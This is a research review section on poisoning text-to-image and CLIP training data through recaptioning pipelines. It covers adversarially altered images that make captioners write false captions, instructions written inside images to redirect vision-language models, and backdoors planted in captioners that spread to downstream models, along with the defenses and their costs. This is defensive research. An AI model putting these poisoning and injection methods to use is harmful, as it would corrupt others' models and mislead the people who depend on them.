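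Kim, Park and Rhee (2024) changed the captions but kept the same photos in *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization*. Naming the unwanted object made the model much less likely to associate it with the rare word, and describing the object in detail often worked better. When they also described the dog in detail, the model associated its features less with the rare word. This was bad for personalization, but it's further evidence that the model associates a visual detail with the words that describe it.

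They also surveyed 130 people about pictures from DreamBooth, a common personalization method. In 68.8% of responses, people said the version trained with detailed captions was better at leaving out the unwanted objects, and in 10.9% they chose the standard version. Telling the finished model what to leave out of a picture worked less well than fixing the captions before training.

This is encouraging for recaptioning, but the settings differ. A personalization dataset has only a few photos, and its captioner is given instructions that identify the subject and say to describe everything else. A web-scale captioner has no information about which of the many details in a picture an attacker planted. The objects in these photos were also mostly large, whereas a planted logo may be small.

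The choice of captioner mattered even with these instructions. Kim and colleagues found that BLIP-2 left out the detail they needed, and that LLaVA tended to describe the subject too much and the other objects too little. They instead used a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

A direct test would be fairly small. Someone could recaption Jang and colleagues' 3,000 backpack-attack images, once briefly and once in detail, fine-tune SDXL on each version, and count the logos in the images each model generates.

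### Recognizing a detail and mentioning it

Captioners can often recognize a planted attribute if someone asks about it. To measure their attack, Naseh and colleagues gave LLaVA pictures from their poisoned models and asked questions such as "Do you see a top hat? Answer in Yes or No." LLaVA's answers on 500 pictures matched human judgments 97.6% of the time for a planted skin color and 90.4% for a planted object.

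However, a question about an image already names the attribute it asks about. A captioner told to describe a picture gets no such prompt to mention a hat, and a developer can ask about the hat only if they already suspect it. *What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap by counting "know but cannot tell" cases, where a model answers a question about an image correctly but leaves the same information out of its caption. The paper reports a significant gap between how well models answer questions and how well they write captions.

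In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a text-only model answer 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images from the captions alone, to measure how much information the captions lose. Compared with answering from the images, scores fell by 9.2 to 16.4% for strong proprietary captioners and by 11 to 32.4% for open ones. Models that were almost equally good at answering questions about images could differ by up to 32% when judged by their captions, so a developer replacing web captions can't choose a captioner by its score on ordinary image questions.

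One instruction in that benchmark gives the captioner a checklist of things to describe, such as the objects present and their colors. A developer worried about planted details could add logos, clothing and headwear to the list. This would probably catch the top hat and the red tie, but an attacker who knows or guesses the list can choose something else, such as the yellow wall that one of Naseh and colleagues' successful attacks planted behind the president.

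### Inspecting images in sets

A logo on one backpack is unremarkable, but the same logo on many different things reveals the attack. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about one picture at a time, it rejected poisoned pictures only about as often as it wrongly rejected the originals. They therefore propose inspecting images in sets. In a small demonstration, they showed GPT-4o several pictures in one conversation and asked about them as a group. Once GPT-4o noticed the logo in one picture, it consistently found the logo in later ones. Combining four pictures into a single image often worked too, but GPT-4o missed some of the poisoned ones. They consider the method too expensive for large datasets in this form and leave a cheaper version to later work.

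Random sets would work only if a large share of the data were poisoned. If a quarter of the images have the logo, a random set of ten has a 76% chance of containing at least two of them. If an attacker has planted 400 top hats among 200,000 images, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,600. To find an attack that small, the developer would first have to group images by the words in their captions. In the earlier example, about four out of five pictures with captions about Einstein writing would show a top hat, which is hard to miss. Synthetic captions might be useful for this grouping, since they describe what is visible more consistently than web text does. The number of word combinations is enormous, but the developer could start with the rare ones, where a few hundred planted images have the most influence.

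In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on already trained models. They planted 17 attributes using Naseh and colleagues' approach, generated pictures from suspect prompts, and asked a vision-language model which unrequested attributes kept recurring. Detection accuracy rose from 68.1% with three pictures at a time to 78.6% with five and 91.6% with ten. These figures are probably optimistic, because people had first selected pictures that clearly showed the planted attribute. The method also requires a suspect prompt, which a developer who groups training images by caption would not need.

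An attacker can also stay below the detection threshold. Cai and colleagues flag an attribute only if it appears at least three times and its frequency exceeds the expected one by more than 60 percentage points. This threshold suits their poisoned models, which showed the planted attribute in nearly 90% of pictures. But in Naseh and colleagues' attack, the president was bald with a red tie in 64.6% of pictures against an expected 12.0%, a difference of only 53 points. Naseh and colleagues advise attackers not to push the rate too close to 100%, because users would be more likely to notice. The logos that Jang and colleagues planted without a trigger never appeared in more than 45% of pictures on average, so they would usually escape detection too. A lower threshold would catch more of these attacks but raise more false alarms about harmless regularities.

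## Images altered so that the captioner describes them wrongly

A caption that leaves out Einstein's top hat is still accurate, but an attacker can also alter an image so that the captioner writes something false. If tiny changes to a photo of a statue lead the captioner to write "a cat sitting on a stone ledge", the pipeline replaces the original alt-text with that sentence and trains on a statue captioned as a cat. Full replacement would normally remove a dirty-label poison like this, but here it creates one from an altered image, and the attacker doesn't have to write any text.

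### How a captioner comes to write a false caption

A captioner generates text from an image encoder's representation of a picture, so two pictures with nearly the same representation get nearly the same caption. In a mislabeling attack, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of a statue photo until the encoder gives it a representation close to that of a cat photo. The captioner's language model then works normally and writes a fluent, detailed description of a cat. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the captioner, although a captioner compromised during its own training could also write false captions.

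Nightshade uses the same kind of alteration but aims it at a different encoder:

| | What a person sees | What the captioner writes | What the image generator trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | a dog | "dog" | something close to a cat |
| Mislabeling attack | a statue | "cat" | a statue |

Both attacks need the two encoders to disagree, since a caption that matches what the generator receives does little harm.

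Researchers knew that altered images could fool captioning models long before developers adopted recaptioning. In one example from *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017), a captioning model correctly located the plates in an altered picture but labelled each one "a window on a building". A false caption misled only its reader at the time, but with recaptioning it can also become training data for another model.

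### From false captions to a poisoned model

Wu and colleagues tested the whole attack, from altered image to poisoned generator. They used photos from two large collections, LAION-Aesthetics and Photo-Concept-Bucket, and chose 25 pairs of common concepts, such as cat and statue, for each. They changed no pixel by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. The captioners were LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, open models that developers have used to caption training images.

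The attack succeeded on 71% to 93% of images, depending on the captioner and the collection. It averaged 91% on Photo-Concept-Bucket and 72% on LAION-Aesthetics. Wu and colleagues suspect that LAION-Aesthetics was harder because many of its images show one object on a plain background, which leaves less detail to hide the changes in.

Most of the false captions clearly described the intended concept. Part of the test for success was whether a caption had a higher CLIP similarity to the cat photo than to the statue photo. Captions of unaltered statue photos were closer to the statue by about 27 points, while captions of 90% of the altered ones were closer to the cat by more than 15 points. The captions were of normal length, about 120 characters. Varying the amount of detail requested, through four other captioning instructions, made almost no difference.

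The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 image-caption pairs, including 125 mislabeled images for each of the 25 concepts. Images generated for the poisoned concepts failed to match their prompts 88% to 98% of the time, compared with 9% for a clean model. With CogVLM's captions, the mismatch rate was 95% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX. One poisoned model produced sunflowers when prompted for a cow.

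The attack also often succeeded with far fewer images. Its success rate was 58% with 25 mislabeled images per concept, 82% with 50, 89% with 100 and 95% with 125.

Wu and colleagues' experiments favored the attacker by training only on altered images that the captioner had mislabeled, whereas a real attacker would also publish some that failed. This advantage is modest. At a mislabeling rate of 71%, an attacker would need about 176 altered images to get 125 false captions, and the rest would enter the data as correctly captioned statues.

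The share of poison is a bigger concern, because the mislabeled images made up 3,125 of the 12,500 fine-tuning pairs, or 25%, far more than anyone could plant in a web-scale dataset. The researchers also trained one model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch on about 500,000 pairs with 500 mislabeled images per concept. Poison made up about 2.5% of that dataset, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

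The overall share overstates the difficulty, because the attacker has to outweigh only the clean images of one concept. If a mislabeling attack needed altered images equal to 2% of the concept's clean images, as Nightshade did, then a concept that appears in 0.04% of a dataset of 600 million pairs would take about 4,800. Nobody has measured this ratio for mislabeling attacks, and it could be considerably higher, since crude mismatched pairs needed five to ten times as many images as Nightshade.

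Recaptioning gave no measurable protection in these tests. Wu and colleagues compared the mislabeled images with unaltered images whose captions they had falsified by hand. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the mislabeled images were more effective with all three captioners and both collections, in one case scoring 95% against 85%. The researchers think the alterations make the images harder to learn from, so each image changes the model more. The advantage disappeared on the larger models, with scores of 94% against 93% on SDXL and 99% against 100% on FLUX.

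All of these experiments used text-to-image models. The attack may be weaker against CLIP, because a new CLIP model's image encoder may resemble the captioner's. If the new encoder learned to represent the altered statue image as something like a cat, the caption "cat" would fit, and ordinary statues would be largely unaffected. This guess would need to be tested.

Altered images of this kind may become common on the web even without malicious intent. Wu and colleagues published their code and plan to release a tool, Hemlock, that visual artists could use to deter unauthorized training, much as they now use Nightshade.

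### Captioners that the attacker can't inspect

The attacker in the main experiments had a copy of the captioner. Without one, the basic attack worked on fewer than 1% of images. Wu and colleagues therefore designed alterations that worked on several public image encoders at once, hoping that they would also work on captioners the attacker had no copy of. These alterations worked on LLaVA 73% of the time and BLIP-3 81% of the time, but on CogVLM only 19% of the time, probably because its encoder differs more from the public ones.

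The same method made Microsoft's commercial captioning service mislabel 42% of images and Google's mislabel 45%. An attacker can submit images to such a service before publishing them and keep only those it describes wrongly. Wu and colleagues did this for four pairs of concepts, using about five queries per image, too few for existing methods to detect as suspicious. Stable Diffusion models failed 82% of the time after fine-tuning on Microsoft's captions for these images and 73% after fine-tuning on Google's. When the researchers reported the problem, Microsoft replied that it saw no security impact.

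The attack transfers because many captioners use the same image encoder or closely similar ones. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can prepare an image using an open encoder, then use that image against any system built on the same encoder. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents a single reusable alteration that disrupts many CLIP encoders and changes the captions of large vision-language models. An attacker therefore doesn't have to know which captioner a developer uses, as long as the captioner's encoder is similar enough to public ones.

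### Tests on captioners from 2025 and 2026

Developers now use stronger captioners than the three open ones in Wu and colleagues' study, but the newer models are also vulnerable. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. It also introduced the test that later studies adopted. In this test, a model captions both the altered photo and the picture whose content the attacker wants described, and a language model scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1.

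Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They altered 1,000 photos using three public CLIP encoders, then had 15 vision-language models describe them. An attack counted as successful if the captions' similarity was above 0.5. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model writing the caption | Attack success |
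|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.0% |

JoyAI-Image's developers used Qwen3-VL-8B as their captioner. Gemma 3, the most resistant model in the table, is the predecessor of MOSS-Image's captioner. Its true attack success rate may be lower than 28%. Four weak attacks that succeeded at most 2% of the time on the other open models scored 9% to 16% on Gemma, which suggests that the test sometimes counts Gemma's captions as matching when the attack had no effect.

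Letting a model reason before it answers hardly helped. With reasoning turned on, the attack's success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the alteration corrupts the model's representation of the image before reasoning begins.

The size of the alteration mattered much more. In a smaller test, the average success rate on three commercial models was 60% when pixels could change by up to 16 brightness levels. It fell to 28% at 8 levels and 4% at 4 levels. A tool that reliably detects changes of 8 levels or more would therefore prevent most successful attacks, even if it missed smaller changes.

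A more recent attack from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) succeeded on 93% of 100 images with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying any of these models in advance. These figures count a similarity of 0.3 as success. For a version of the attack that did query each model, raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced the success rate from 97% to 69% with GPT-5, from 85% to 59% with Gemini and from 70% to 31% with Claude. The lower threshold may still be reasonable, since human judges agreed with its results on 93.7% of 300 images.

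To make a generator associate "cat" with statues, an attacker needs the caption to mention a cat, but the caption needn't get anything else about the attacker's cat photo right. Neither threshold measures exactly that. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also gave each target picture three keywords. With the version that queried the models, 78% to 91% of captions contained at least one keyword, but only 13% to 22% contained all three. These rates would be more informative if they showed how often the matching keyword was the main subject.

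The published results are also too inconsistent to show which captioner is safest. Both teams tested an older attack, Feature Optimal Alignment, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the same threshold of 0.3, Yuan and colleagues measured a success rate of 82%, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 20%. They may have used different encoders to prepare the images, which could explain part of the gap. The attack's original paper, *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), found Claude 3.5 more resistant than GPT-4o, but Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for the two companies' 2026 models.

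None of these newer studies trained an image generator on the false captions. If such captions are as harmful as the ones in Wu and colleagues' experiments, even the lower success rates would be enough to poison a generator. At the 44.5% success rate for GPT-5.4, an attacker would need about 280 altered images to get 125 false captions.

### CaptionFool and reusable patches

The attacks above calculate a separate alteration for each image. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) produced a pattern that leads a captioner to write the same chosen phrase about any image. The pattern replaces seven small squares, about 1.2% of the picture, and can be more visible than the alterations in the other attacks. On 50 test photos, it succeeded 94% of the time on average for ordinary words, such as "balloon" and "pillow", and 96% for offensive ones. With three squares, the rate for ordinary words fell to 52%.

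Parekh tested only BLIP, a 2022 captioner, with full access to it, and did not train another model on the captions. Nobody knows whether a similar pattern would work on a current captioner that the attacker can't inspect.

A reusable pattern could bring back an attack that ordinary mislabeling probably can't. Replacing every caption breaks the link between patch and target class in Carlini and Terzis's target-caption backdoor. The link returns if the patch is a pattern that also makes the captioner name the target class. A CLIP model trained on the resulting pairs could then learn to treat the patch as a trigger.

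Another weakness of this approach is that it puts the same seven squares on hundreds of unrelated photos. These should be easier to find than hundreds of different, nearly invisible alterations. A developer could also look for unrelated pictures with suspiciously similar captions.

### Defenses and what they cost

The defense that takes the least compute is to give the captioner a JPEG-compressed copy of each image. This stopped all of the mislabeling in Wu and colleagues' basic test. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found it much less effective against the newer attack on GPT-5, which succeeded on 94% of 50 images without compression and on 90% to 96% with it. Averaging neighboring pixels reduced the attack's success rate to 56%, but it also removes fine detail that a captioner might need.

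Many developers already check how well each new caption fits its image, and a false caption should fit badly. Wu and colleagues tested several filters, setting each to discard 5% of clean pairs. The alignment check, which uses CLIP similarity, removed all of the poison from the basic attack. A filter for poor image quality removed 6%, one for unnatural captions 1%, and one for pairs that were hard for the generator to learn 45%. With the alignment check at that setting, a developer with a billion images would lose 50 million good ones. Attackers who anticipated these defenses largely defeated them.

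A more thorough option is diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and has an image generator remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. Wu and colleagues applied one such method, DiffPure, to every image before captioning. It reduced mislabeling to 1.7%, even for images designed to withstand the defenses that need less compute, but it removed so much detail that captions of clean images got worse. The average CLIP similarity between these captions and the original images fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the dataset fell below 0.2, a common cutoff for discarding image-caption pairs.

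The researchers trained a generator on captions from purified clean images to see how much this mattered. When they asked it for two small birds on rocks by the sea, the picture had no birds. Purification was also slow, taking more than 26 days for 50,000 images on one Nvidia TITAN RTX graphics card. At that speed, a billion images would take one card about 1,400 years. Newer hardware is much faster. DiffPure's model was trained on ImageNet and may have handled varied web photos badly, so a current image model might preserve more detail. It would still have to process every image, because the developer doesn't know which ones an attacker altered.

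Using several captioners, as SANA's developers did, helps less than one might expect. Wu and colleagues had LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM each caption every image, then tried two ways of choosing among the captions against an attacker who had again anticipated the defenses.

| How the pipeline chose a caption | Altered images with a false caption | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly at random | 38% | 60% |
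| Always the highest CLIP similarity | 99% | 84% |

The 38% is close to the one-third expected from a random choice if an alteration fooled only one of the three captioners. Choosing the caption with the highest CLIP similarity made things worse, because the attacker had designed the images to score well with the false caption. If attackers can predict the quality measure, the pipeline may therefore choose the false caption over two accurate ones.

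A developer could instead keep an image only if all the captioners name the same main subject. Nobody seems to have tested this against mislabeling attacks. In Wu and colleagues' test on unfamiliar captioners, the attack fooled CogVLM on only 19% of images, so at most 19% could have passed a check that required all three captioners to agree on the false subject. But the check would help little if the captioners had similar weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues showed the same altered images to every model, and the attack fooled GLM-4.6V on 87.1% of them and Qwen3-VL-8B on 80.6%. At least 67.7% of the images must therefore have fooled both models, so a check using those two would miss most of the altered images.

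Agreement checks require another full pass over the dataset for each additional captioner. They would also remove some unaltered images of rare or ambiguous subjects, which a model may most need, because captioners can disagree about them without any attack. The developer could keep more of these images by requiring only broad agreement, so that "a tabby" and "a cat" count as the same subject, but this would make it easier for an attacker to pass off one mushroom as another.

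Comparing each generated caption with the alt-text it replaced could catch images from artists who alter their pictures but leave accurate descriptions on the page. If the alt-text describes a statue and the captioner writes "cat", something is probably wrong. But an attacker who wants to avoid detection can write "cat" in the alt-text too. The check would also discard many good images, since alt-text often has little to do with the picture.

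### Words inside the image

An attacker can also add visible text to an image. A captioner might mistake a written label for a description of the image, copy the words into the caption, or follow them as an instruction. In all three cases, the attacker's text affects the training captions even though the captioner never receives the alt-text.

Misleading labels are the best studied of these alterations. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word to a scene, such as a card reading "basketball" beside a cat, and the model classifies the image by the word. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a handwritten label could override what CLIP recognized in a photo. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photos of real objects with misleading words beside them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) summarizes the result as an average 26% drop in accuracy across 99 vision-language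 models.

These results may overstate the danger for captioning. A model given a fixed choice between "cat" and "basketball" has to pick one, but a captioner can write "a cat next to a card that says 'basketball'", which is accurate and would probably do little harm. Westerhoff and colleagues found that large vision-language models were still vulnerable, especially those with weak image encoders, but that larger language models reduced the vulnerability and improved understanding of written text. Current captioners may therefore be better at treating a label as an object in the scene.

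The CLIP-based alignment check won't reliably catch these captioning mistakes, because CLIP is also sensitive to words written in an image. If the captioner writes "a basketball" for a photo of a cat with a card that reads "basketball", the word on the card may raise the CLIP similarity of the false caption. Using a model less sensitive to written words would make the check safer.

Even an accurate transcription lets the attacker put chosen words into the data. Yao and colleagues' text trigger "zx", for example, would return to the captions if the attacker painted it on the boats' hulls. If "zx" appeared almost nowhere else in the data, a CLIP model could learn to associate it with boats. Nobody appears to have tested this attack. It might be weaker than the original, because the caption would present "zx" as writing on the hull, and the model might mainly learn what those letters look like.

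Developers who want their models to generate legible text, such as those of JoyAI-Image, have good reason to keep transcribing the text in training images. They could still look for otherwise rare strings that appear in many images, especially images of the same kind of object. Brand names and team logos would cause false alarms, but a meaningless code on hundreds of boats would stand out.

Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, tried to avoid such filters by using a different misleading word on each image. Matching words to images improved the success rate on CLIP by 21% compared with choosing words at random, and the approach also worked on InstructBLIP, which can write captions. It is less useful for poisoning one concept, because an attacker who wants a generator to confuse cats with basketballs needs many captions about basketballs and so must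 repeat some words or close synonyms.

Instructions written in an image could give an attacker more control over the caption. *QuISE* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers placed a new task inside an image to replace the user's. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), researchers added sentences such as "Do not describe the image" to photos of a tiger and asked models "What is shown in the image?", which is very close to a captioning instruction. They found that the attack's success depended strongly on the model's parameter count. A model must be able to read an instruction to follow it, so models that read text better could be easier to attack this way, even though misleading labels would be less effective against them.

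If a captioner obeyed such instructions, the attacker could tell it to name an object that isn't there or to leave something out. Leaving something out would help the attacks that plant an unmentioned logo or top hat. How often current captioners would obey during a real recaptioning run is unknown. A developer can tell the captioner to describe any writing in the image rather than obey it, but this works only if the captioner follows the developer's instruction over the attacker's.

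Researchers have also tried making image encoders less responsive to written words. *Dyslexify* (2025) identifies the parts of CLIP that pass written text on to its final representation and switches them off without retraining. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applied a similar change to the encoders of several large vision-language models, which then answered questions more accurately about images with misleading text.

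A captioner with such an encoder would be worse at transcribing signs and book covers, which would hinder developers who want legible text in generated pictures. They could instead have one model describe a copy of the image with the writing covered, and have a text-recognition model record the words separately, marked as visible text. This should prevent labels and instructions from changing the description, but a printed "zx" would still reach the training data through the transcription.

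## Backdoored or biased captioners and the move of trust to them

A developer could cover up or ignore every word in an image and still get false captions, because the captioner itself may be faulty. Someone may have tampered with its training, or it may have learned biases from ordinary data. In the attacks described so far, the captioner worked as intended and failed only on images that an attacker had prepared. Parekh's seven squares, for example, made an ordinary copy of BLIP write a chosen phrase.

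If an altered image fools a sound captioner, the developer can discard that image and keep the other captions. A faulty captioner will give the next image of the same kind the same false caption, so the developer has to repair or replace the model and caption the images again.

### Planting a backdoor in a captioner

A captioner learns from images with written descriptions, so an attacker can poison it in much the same way as a CLIP model. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, added random noise wherever an object detector found an object in the images they poisoned, so the trigger looked different in every picture. They replaced the captions of these images with "you are under attack", and the trained captioner wrote that sentence for nearly all new images with the noise and for 2 to 5% of clean images.

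Making a captioner produce thousands of identical captions would be a poor way to attack a recaptioning pipeline. A developer would soon notice the repetition, and the usual CLIP-similarity check should remove most of the captions.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, computed a faint pattern, 16 pixels square, that made an object detector mistake a dog for a cat. They put the pattern in the middle of each dog and changed only the word "dog" to "cat" in the caption. They also gave the captioner the clean version of every poisoned image so that it could learn what difference the pattern made. Moving the pattern from the middle of the dog to a corner of its bounding box cut the attack's success rate from 86% to about 50%. Three standard methods for finding poisoned examples could not separate them from clean ones. However, the captioners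 were small by current standards.

*TokenSwap* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trained a captioner to name the right objects but reverse their roles when an image contained a small patch of random noise. A picture of a dog chasing a man might then get the caption "a man chasing a dog". This behavior is hard to train into a captioner because only two words change, and they are different in each caption, so the researchers gave those words extra weight in the training loss. Changing the loss requires control of the training process, so the attacker would have to be someone who trains or fine-tunes the captioner, not just the author of a web page.

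How much TokenSwap would matter for recaptioning depends on the model trained on the captions. Zhang and colleagues point out that CLIP-style models barely distinguish who is doing what to whom, so a correct caption and its reversed version get almost the same representation. Training on reversed captions would probably do little harm to a CLIP model, but it could do more harm to a text-to-image model, since users expect it to draw the dog behind the man when they ask for that.

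*Shadowcast*, by contrast, needs neither a trigger nor false text. To make a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) started with photos of Biden and descriptions that named him. They then altered each photo almost invisibly, as Nightshade does, so that the model's image encoder represented it much like a photo of Trump. No pixel changed by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. A model trained on these pairs learns to call Trump Biden.

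The same method also produced misleading descriptions, such as one that called junk food nutritious. It still worked in three of four tasks after the training images were compressed as JPEGs. Recaptioning the captioner's own training data might not help either, because an accurate new caption could still name Biden.

| Attack | What the captioner gets wrong | Poisoned share | Success | What the attacker controls |
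|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' object-oriented attack | writes one fixed sentence | 30% | 95–98% | the training dataset |
| Fan and colleagues' targeted attack | misnames one object | 2.1–5% | 81–90% | some training examples |
| Zhang and colleagues' TokenSwap | reverses two objects' roles | 50% | 73–85% on Flickr30k | the dataset and the training process |
| Xu and colleagues' Shadowcast | misnames one subject, without a trigger | 1.4% | over 95% for Trump, over 80% for a car's warning light | some training examples |

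TokenSwap also reached 75% with a poisoning rate of 10%, on the older captioner BLIP-2 and a smaller dataset. Shadowcast's 1.4% was only 50 examples, because the clean data had 3,500 image descriptions. If the share of poisoned examples matters most, a captioner fine-tuned on a million descriptions would need about 14,000 of them. In the experiments on language models, 250 documents were enough at every size tested, which suggests that the number may matter more, but this has to be measured for captioners.

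### From one captioner to the models that train on its captions

Backdoors in language models often fail to spread through the text those models write. According to *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), poisoned language models write mostly clean training data, even when 40% of their own training data is poisoned. The attacker doesn't control the questions the developer asks, and those questions rarely lead the model to produce the poisoned content. A captioner lacks this protection because its inputs are images from the web, where anyone can publish them.

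If an attacker plants Fan and colleagues' backdoor in a captioner and then posts 350 photos of dogs with the faint pattern, a success rate of 85% means the captioner writes "cat" for about 300 of them. A new CLIP model then trains on about 300 images that share a pattern and a false label, as many as Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor that worked half the time. The new model might inherit the trigger as well as the false captions, although perhaps only for pictures of dogs. If the attacker had written the false captions as alt-text instead, full replacement would have removed them.

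A captioner poisoned with Shadowcast could do more damage than false alt-text, because it would misname genuine photos published by other people, and the attacker wouldn't have to post any more pictures. If the subject it misnames appeared in 0.04% of a dataset of 600 million images, or 240,000 photos, an 80% success rate would make 192,000 captions false. That is nearly 4,000 false captions for each of the 50 poisoned examples, compared with one for each pair planted with false alt-text. The real number would probably be lower, because Xu and colleagues measured success with questions such as "Who is this person?", and a captioner asked to describe a photo might not name anyone.

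*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) lists poisoned captioners as an indirect way to attack text-to-image models. However, no published experiment seems to have tested the whole attack, from a backdoored captioner to a CLIP or text-to-image model trained on its captions. Researchers have tested the steps separately. The four attacks above show that captioners can learn to write false captions. Wu and colleagues showed that false captions from a fooled captioner poison image generators, and Carlini and Terzis showed that patched images with false captions poison CLIP.

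The closest test of the whole process, from a backdoored captioner to a model trained on its captions, used another vision-language model as the final model. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added a trigger to 5% of a model's fine-tuning images and replaced the matching captions with refusals. They then used this model to teach other models. In one version, the students trained on the teacher's written captions, much as they would after recaptioning, and some of the students' images contained the trigger. The students learned the backdoor, and it grew stronger as the share of triggered images rose and training continued. Removing the refusals from the students' training text made the attack succeed much less often.

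This experiment shows that a backdoor can pass from one model to another through written captions, and that removing the bad captions largely stops it. A developer can easily search for refusals, but a caption that says "cat" instead of "dog" is much harder to find. In the filtering test, the trigger also appeared in 10% or 15% of the student models' training images, far more than anyone could plant in web-scale data.

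In Fu and colleagues' main method, students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. The attack then still worked on 78 to nearly 100% of triggered images, even with the refusals removed. Developers who recaption images normally keep only the text, so the attack can't reach their models through these probabilities.

Even a backdoor that only produces refusals could be useful to an attacker. MOSS-Image's pipeline uses the web caption when the generated one is missing. If such a pipeline treats a refusal as a missing caption, an attacker could trigger a refusal to get the web caption back into training. Nobody seems to have tried this.

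### Bias without an attacker

Captioners also make systematic mistakes without tampering. *VisBias* (2025) collected 11,200 image descriptions from each of several models. "Doctor" appeared mostly in descriptions of men and "nurse" mostly in descriptions of women, and "muslim" appeared only in descriptions of Middle Eastern people.

Accuracy also varies a lot from one attribute to another. *BiasIG* (2026) tested BLIP-2, InternVL and two versions of MiniCPM-V on 1,000 generated pictures of people. The models identified sex correctly in 97 to 100% of cases, race in 74 to 89%, and age group in only 32 to 82%. A captioner told to mention people's ages would therefore add many false details.

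These associations reach the models that learn from the captions. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the whole dataset by perceived gender and race. They could predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion from what appeared together in the data. They also found that the web data disproportionately linked men, and people labelled as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime. Recaptioning thus replaces one biased source of text with another. It could reduce bias if the captioner describes only what is visible, or add to it if the captioner infers details that are not.

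Captioners describe some cultures more accurately than others. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested several models on pictures of festivals and emergencies involving fire. The models recognized well-known Western festivals but often gave vague names to others, and they sometimes mislabeled emergencies as celebrations. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) cites earlier work that found a similar gap between Western and East Asian subjects. A new model trained on vague captions doesn't learn names it could have learned from the alt-text, as with birds and aircraft. It also learns a false association when a caption calls a burning building a festival.

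Captioners also name objects that aren't in the picture. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, used GPT-4o to check every object mentioned in captions of 1,000 images. It classified 17% of the objects named by LLaVA as missing from the image, compared with 20% for the captioner Share-Captioner and 19% for the original web captions. The generated captions mentioned about three times as many objects as the web captions, so they averaged just over one invented object each, compared with about 0.4 for the web captions.

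Some of these inventions come from the captioner's language habits. The researchers measured how predictable each word was to a captioning model from the preceding text alone, without the image. Invented words tended to be more predictable than others, though the two groups overlapped a lot. For example, a captioner trained on text that often mentions spoons beside bowls may add a spoon to a picture that has only a bowl. It's likely to make the same mistake with many pictures of bowls.

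Despite their mistakes, the new captions produced better results than the web captions on average. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set and tested whether its pictures had the right colors, positions, numbers and features. The average score was 36.5% with web captions, 38.8% with LLaVA's and 41.5% with Share-Captioner's. Reducing the influence of suspect words added 1.5 points for either captioner. They also fine-tuned two copies of the model on different captions of the same images. The copies' predictions diverged at first and then stayed apart, so more training did not cancel out the differences between the captions.

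Repetitive wording in captions causes problems even when every caption is true. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) found that generated captions made a model better at video search but worse at classification than captions written by users. Its developers suspected that repetitive phrases, which they found in about 3% of the captions, were the cause. CLIP can also learn to rely on the summary sentence that usually opens a long caption. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) tries to prevent this by dropping that sentence during training. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) reports that the uniform sentence structure of long synthetic captions misleads CLIP's text encoder.

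Consistent errors can also come from how a developer uses a good captioner. If the captioner sees a whole photo but the training code crops it to a square, the caption may mention a person who is no longer in the picture. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for text-to-image models, compared captioning images before and after cropping and found little difference in the results, but cropping first made captioning faster.

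### Why consistent errors do more harm than scattered ones

A captioner that gets 1% of a billion images wrong writes 10 million false captions. The harm depends on how these errors are distributed. Suppose the dataset covers 20,000 subjects with 50,000 images each. A captioner that makes its mistakes at random will miscaption about 500 images of each subject, while one that always misnames the same 200 subjects will miscaption all 50,000 images of each and be right about all the other subjects.

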